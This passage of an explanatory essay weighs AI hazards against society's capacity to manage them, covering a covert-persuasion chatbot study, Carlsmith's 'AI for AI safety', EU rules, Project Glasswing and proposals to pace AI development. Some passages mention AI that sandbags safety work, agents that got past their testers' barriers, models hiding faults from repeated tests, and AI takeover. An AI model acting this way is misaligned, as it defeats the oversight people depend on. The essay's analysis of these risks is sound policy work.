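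These people had agreed to a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people who had used it for four weeks took part in the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had a normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

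| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it was rare. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The experimenters then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations about it, but 40% still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

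The same participants had earlier been paid to discuss social media with the chatbot. When it quietly favoured social media, their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of this change remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift attitudes when people do raise the subject, and it might matter more for topics they ask about every day.

Users would probably notice if a company made its chatbot bring up a subject constantly. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok attracted wide attention when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues conclude that to have much effect, a company would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to cause a backlash.

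A change of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote, but the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no change. The experiment makes it less likely that a company could quietly turn public opinion within two months. It doesn't test the main argument for gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI replacing people's work and would hold even if nobody's opinions changed.

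### AI for AI safety

AI may also increase society's capacity to manage it. In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith argued that people should use AI as much as possible to improve the three security factors in his model: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. For example, AI could research how to control the motives of later systems, or find and repair flaws in the world's software. It could forecast dangers, or help governments negotiate agreements and check that others are keeping them. It might also improve backdrop capacity, meaning how well civilisation functions in general.

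He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next generation safe. The safety loop has to keep pace with the capabilities loop or help people slow it down.

This could fail if safety research relies more on human labour than capabilities research does, a worry Carlsmith discusses in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Suppose a safety project and a capabilities project would each take people ten years, and AI works 100 times faster on whatever it can do. If AI can do 99% of the capabilities project, that project will take about ten weeks. If AI can do only 90% of the safety project, because people must check the rest, that project will take about thirteen months.

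Carlsmith's plan depends on a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Suppose that, on an imaginary scale, AI can do the first at a score of 70 and the second at 85. If scores rise by 10 points a year, the period lasts eighteen months. If they rise by 30 points a year, it lasts six months, but better precautions that raised the second score to 100 would extend it to a year.

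There may be no such period, if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough. It may also pass too quickly, or people may be unable to get good safety work out of the systems they have. Carlsmith identifies three deeper objections:

- People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad.
- An AI that wants power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well.
- Any AI capable enough to help may already be capable of taking over.

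MIRI's leaders reject the plan. As Carlsmith describes their view in early 2024, people should enhance human intelligence before trying to align advanced AI, which would require a long halt to AI development. Carlsmith doubts that governments would sustain one, and thinks it would be foolish to give up in advance on such a powerful source of help. He still considers restraint important, and suggests that if people can slow AI only for a limited time, the sweet spot may be the best time to do it.

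Carlsmith also concedes that the plan could give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in people believing that more AI will make AI safe, though this doesn't make the idea wrong.

Help from even well-behaved AI could raise society's capacity to manage the technology at first but lower it over a decade. Carlsmith notes that people who hand safety work over to AI may come to understand that work less and depend more on AI, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

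A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to separating AI's capability from the level of capability that developers can handle safely, because most actions affect both. Carlsmith agreed that the two aren't independent, but he still finds the separation natural because risk grows with capability and safety has to improve to match.

### Hazards that respond to safeguards

Some hazards and the safeguards against them influence each other. An earthquake can't respond to a building code, but a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window. A sufficiently capable AI agent can also look for a way round a safeguard, so what it does depends on the safeguards it meets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the barriers the company had put around them.

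This can happen even if the AI does not intend to evade anything. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns that developers who use the same tests many times will create selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose 20% of newly trained models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 90% of them. If developers discard every model that fails, only about 2.4% of the models that pass will be faulty. But if they use the same test and adjust each failed model until it passes, and half of these adjustments merely hide the fault, 11% of the models they approve will be faulty.

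The post still predicts that developers could use about half a dozen different safeguards that no current or near-future model could defeat all at once. That is plausible if the safeguards have different weaknesses. But past success is weaker evidence that a safeguard will keep working against a model that can adapt to it than that a levee will keep holding back a river.

### When to estimate hazard and capacity separately

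Over a short period, one can usually treat capacity as fixed. arXiv can't train hundreds of moderators by next week, and a town won't fill its floodplain with houses in a month. Over several years, capacity can change. Suppose the number of attempted frauds in the earlier example doubles every year for three years. The share that succeeds might stay at 5%, double each year as bank staff fall behind, or halve each year as the staff get better tools.

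| Successful frauds, at a yearly rate | Banks stay the same | Banks fall behind | Banks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After one month | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| After one year | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| After three years | 400 | 3,200 | 50 |

An analyst who ignored changes in the banks would be nearly right after a month, but after three years the estimate of 400 would be too low or too high by a factor of eight. Even a perfect forecast of the hazard wouldn't help much, because the number of attempts is the same in every column.

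A technology's hazards and society's capacity to manage them are also easier to treat separately when the change is small. A slightly better model that few people use will leave courts, voters and moderators about as capable as before, so a company deciding whether to release it can reasonably assume that present defences will stay as they are. That assumption would make little sense for AI that could do most people's jobs. The assumption can also fail after many small releases that each seemed to change little, or after one small increase that pushes an institution past its limit.

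In these cases, analysts have to forecast hazard and capacity together, including which will change first. Suppose 50 frauds succeed each year, attempts will double once, and new bank tools will halve the share that succeeds. If the tools arrive a year before the extra attempts, 75 frauds will succeed over the two years. If they arrive a year after, 150 will. The order doesn't affect how capable the criminals and the banks eventually become, but it changes how much harm occurs along the way. Banks can repay stolen money, but nobody could repair the harm if a defence came too late to stop a catastrophe that killed everyone.

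## Restricting a technology or preparing society for it

Governments can influence whether a hazard or the defence against it arrives first. They can restrict a technology to delay or prevent the hazard, or they can build society's capacity to cope with it. Laws differ in what officials must establish before restricting something. A hazard-based rule requires them to show only that it can cause a certain kind of harm, while a risk-based rule also requires them to estimate how likely that harm is in normal use.

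### Pesticides, bacon and weedkiller

European pesticide law uses both kinds of rule. A pesticide can be sold only if the EU has approved its active ingredient. Assessors usually estimate how much of the ingredient farm workers, neighbours and consumers will absorb, and compare that amount with a dose they consider safe. But a 2009 regulation also contains hazard-based cut-off criteria, which can rule out an ingredient regardless of the estimated dose. The EU cannot approve an ingredient that it classifies as a known or presumed cause of inherited mutations. If it classifies an ingredient as a known or presumed cause of cancer or reproductive harm, or finds that it disrupts human hormones, it can normally approve the ingredient only if people's exposure is negligible, for example because the ingredient stays inside a closed system.

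Hazard cut-offs let officials restrict a pesticide without predicting whether millions of farmers will wear gloves, but they can also increase harm. Suppose a pesticide poisons two workers a year, and after a ban farmers switch to a less toxic one that they must spray five times as often. If the replacement poisons four workers a year, the ban has doubled the number of poisonings.

A yes-or-no verdict on a hazard also leaves out how much harm it does. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, put processed meat such as bacon in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer in humans. Tobacco smoke and asbestos are in the same group because IARC classifies things by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, regardless of how many cases they cause. Its experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a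 day raises the chance of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would raise a 5% lifetime chance to 5.9%. Smoking multiplies the chance of lung cancer by 15 to 30. The World Health Organization cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is the usual example of confusion between hazard and risk. IARC called it a probable cause of cancer in 2015, and several regulators then disagreed. The dispute is more complicated than the common explanation, which is that IARC was judging hazard and the regulators were judging risk, so both could be right.

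| Body | Year | What it judged | Conclusion on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 2015 | Hazard | Probably causes cancer in humans |
| European Food Safety Authority | 2015 | Hazard, then risk | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard |
| Joint UN panel on pesticide residues | 2016 | Risk from food | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet |
| European Chemicals Agency | 2017 and 2022 | Hazard only | Evidence does not justify classing it as a carcinogen |
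| US Environmental Protection Agency | 2017 | Hazard, then risk | Not likely to cause cancer in humans |

The explanation works for the UN panel, but the other three bodies considered the same question about hazard as IARC and reached a different conclusion. IARC relied on published studies, while the regulators also used unpublished ones from manufacturers. IARC considered commercial weedkillers, including their other ingredients, whereas the European assessors concentrated on glyphosate itself. The experts also interpreted tumours in laboratory mice differently. The American finding is the least settled, because a federal court ruled in 2022 that the agency had not supported it adequately.

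IARC's category for glyphosate roughly matches the EU's category for presumed carcinogens, so the cut-off would probably have applied if the Chemicals Agency had agreed with IARC. Instead, the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for ten years.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Most of the Act classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit checks and policing. For chatbots and some other systems, it mainly requires transparency. The same program could therefore be exempt from most of the rules when used in a video game but strictly regulated when used in recruitment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want. However, lawmakers assessed whole categories of use in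 advance, so a careful employer and a careless one generally face the same duties.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. The first draft did not cover them, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, and lawmakers added them as generative AI spread. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the rule, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That much computing cost tens of millions of euros in 2024.

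This threshold is closer to a hazard-based rule, because it doesn't depend on how the model is used. It is also only a rough guide to the hazard. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a new model with the same abilities would fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate smaller models individually. In designating them, it may consider how many users they have, which is a measure of exposure.

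The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of models with systemic risk may change with "potential societal adaptation" as well as with the state of the art. This makes sense, because a model may stop being a threat once society has prepared for it. But Article 51 of the Act gives only technological reasons for changing the threshold used to classify these models.

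Shortages of capacity have already delayed parts of the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, mentions that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and AI inside products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

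Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It may still develop a model capable of making them. The ban therefore depends on a system's safeguards as well as its hazards.

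### The case for resilience

Officials can put most of their effort into nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits who can build or obtain a technology. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary action, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that governments should invest in resilience instead.

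They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it rests on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their main worry is that restrictions on AI would have to keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked as well as it has because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they say rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to restrict downloadable models, and then perhaps license each release. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail suddenly in a society that had not prepared.

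They also appeal to history. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free programs have for years been able to search for software flaws at a scale no person could match, and they have mostly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. For a time in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

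The encryption example shows that governments can exaggerate a danger. But encryption mainly protects people, so its history is a weak guide to technologies that are as useful for attack as for defence. The flaw-finding programs are more like those technologies.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible measures by where they act on the path from a technology to its harms. One of its examples is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails, steals secrets from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign government.

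| Stage | Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Changing the AI | Train models to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Changing who has the AI | Offer models only online, and ban customers who misuse them |
| Use | Avoidance | Make staff names and addresses harder to find |
| Initial harm | Defence | Let few employees see the secrets, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Further impact | Remedy | Keep false documents on the servers to mislead the buyer |

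Bernardi and colleagues call the last three measures adaptation, which means reducing harm while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. They expect the first two to become less practical as costs fall. Training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 required. Bernardi and colleagues still want governments to use both kinds of measure.

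### The case for restriction

Society can prepare more slowly than a technology develops. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They add that some damage may become permanent if nobody stops it early.

If the harm were human extinction, no remedy could be entered in the last row of the table, so avoidance and defence would have to succeed every time. This is why a list of ways to make society more resilient seldom reassures people who worry mostly about extinction, even if they agree that each item would help against fraud and hacking.

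Weak institutions are another reason to restrict a technology. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this, and that acting against a few AI companies is easier. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. Someone who expects it to stay bad at policymaking could use the same facts to argue for restrictions. But restrictions also require competent officials, as the delays to the AI Act show.

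A company that withholds a model can release it later, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. For this reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls the risk of misuse from releasing the weights of a highly capable hacking model "persistent and irreversible". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that one group of testers gave it. Waiting therefore keeps more options open, though defenders must also do without the model in the meantime.

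### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, combines parts of both cases. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks governments can't indefinitely keep that ability from spreading.

Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time. These cost more to train every year, so only a few developers can build them and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling. If such a model costs $100 million to train today and the price drops by two-thirds a year, it will cost about $1.2 million in four years. Toner compares this to a world in which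 a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Governments can have an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available. They can lengthen it by foreseeing the ability earlier or by delaying its spread. Suppose a company's private model gains the ability in January and open models match it in July. That gives defenders six months. If testers had foreseen the ability the previous October, and open developers had agreed to wait until September, the buffer would be eleven months.

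Toner therefore supports limited delays, and suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want nothing more drastic. She warns that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary work too hard. She does not apply the idea to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, as they have long had with criminals who get better tools.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

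Anthropic tested this idea on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April the company announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic would instead share the model with eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the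 project as "differential access" and urges governments to act urgently themselves.

The size of the buffer depended on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, also found a step up over earlier models.

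It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Participating companies reported far more flaws, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. A start-up claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. The buffer for finding flaws may therefore have been much shorter than the buffer for exploiting them, or may already have run out.

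The calculation also depends on how far open models lag behind private ones. In July AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. If open models follow the best private model by six or seven months, they would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But if other leading developers first need seven months to reach its level, and open models follow six or seven months behind them, the date would be May or June 2027. With Epoch AI's full range of three to thirteen months, that date could fall between January and December 2027. AISI warns that past gaps don't show whether open models will repeat such a large jump.

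Anthropic's published count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects gives some indication of how well defenders used the time. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
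| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The security specialist Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), had given three reasons for the low number of fixes: the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its finder publishes it had barely begun, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

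The first reason no longer explains much. By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes had gone to those flaws, 61% would have remained unfixed. Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining reported flaws, even without new reports. Some of the flaws are minor, and maintainers may reasonably ignore them. But no one had yet checked tens of thousands of other possible flaws.

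Companies with paid staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used one of Anthropic's weaker models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. So the same technology helped some defenders within weeks while giving others more reports than they could handle. Anthropic had committed 25 times as much in free use of Mythos Preview as in donations to open-source groups. Partners could use the model to fix flaws as well as find them, but the results suggest that more of the money should have gone to maintainers.

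A fix also has to reach users, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The buffer for preparing against this kind of attack is already over, and part of the remedy is to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and installing it.

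The restriction let well-staffed companies close security holes before the model's abilities spread, but its full effect can't be measured because there was no unrestricted release in 2026 to compare it with. In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, so access now depends more on who the user is and less on a single list of partners.

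### Proposals to pace development

Glasswing restricted a model that already existed, but many people in the industry also want to slow the creation of new ones. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

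If a new generation of models would otherwise take four months, a wait of two or three months would stretch that to six or seven, slowing progress to between 57% and 67% of its former speed. The benefit depends on what people do with the time. At the recent rate, open-source maintainers would fix between 190 and 290 of the flaws Anthropic has reported during each wait. Testing a new model for dangerous goals might be a better use of three months, and is closer to what Amodei has in mind.

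In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's company would have to obey the rules too, but a rich company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. In September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an agreement that broke competition law. A law that bound every developer would make such an agreement unnecessary.

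Some critics think pacing goes too far, and others think it does too little. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. MIRI's leaders want a halt, and a three-month wait would not satisfy anyone who thinks researchers are decades from knowing how to control a superintelligence.

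A slowdown that binds only some developers could also shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose the leading companies would gain a dangerous ability in a year, and open models would have it six months later. If the companies delay by three months and open developers don't, defenders will have only three months with the new model before everyone has the ability. If open developers depend on copying the leaders, they will be delayed too, so defenders will keep their six months and gain three more to prepare before the ability first appears.

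Laws also take time to come into force. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, but *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Open models currently trail the leading closed models in hacking ability by less than half that time, so defenders can't wait for the bill to take effect.

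### When restraint and preparation need each other

Whether to spend the next dollar on restraint or preparation depends on how their effects combine. In the simplest case, the risk is the product of two probabilities. If there is a 0.4 chance that somebody attempts a major attack with AI and a 0.5 chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Risk |
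|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restraint halves the hazard | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Preparation halves vulnerability | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

As with evacuation and storm shelters, each measure makes the other less valuable. Restraint lowers the risk by 0.1 if society is unprepared, but by only 0.05 if preparation has halved vulnerability. A government that has prepared well can therefore reasonably accept fewer restrictions, and one that has restricted a technology tightly gains less from preparing for it, at least while the restrictions hold.

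The pattern reverses if capacity works only up to a certain level of hazard. For example, a team might stop 90% of attacks when it faces 100 a month, but only 10% when it faces 200, because it falls too far behind.

| | Attacks a month | Share stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Restraint only | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Preparation only | 200 | 10% | 180 |
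| Both | 100 | 90% | 10 |

Preparation now prevents 20 attacks a month without restraint and 90 with it. Restraint prevents 100 without preparation and 170 with it. A government that tried preparation alone would see almost no benefit and might wrongly conclude that the team was useless. Carlsmith's safety range has a similar limit, since a developer's precautions protect people only from systems within that range.

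Open-source maintainers, who were receiving reports of flaws faster than they could fix them, seem to be in the second situation. Slowing the reports, as some maintainers asked, would make the work manageable, and money to hire more maintainers would let them handle more of it. Neither would work for long if open models soon let attackers find the same flaws, because attackers would not agree to slow down.
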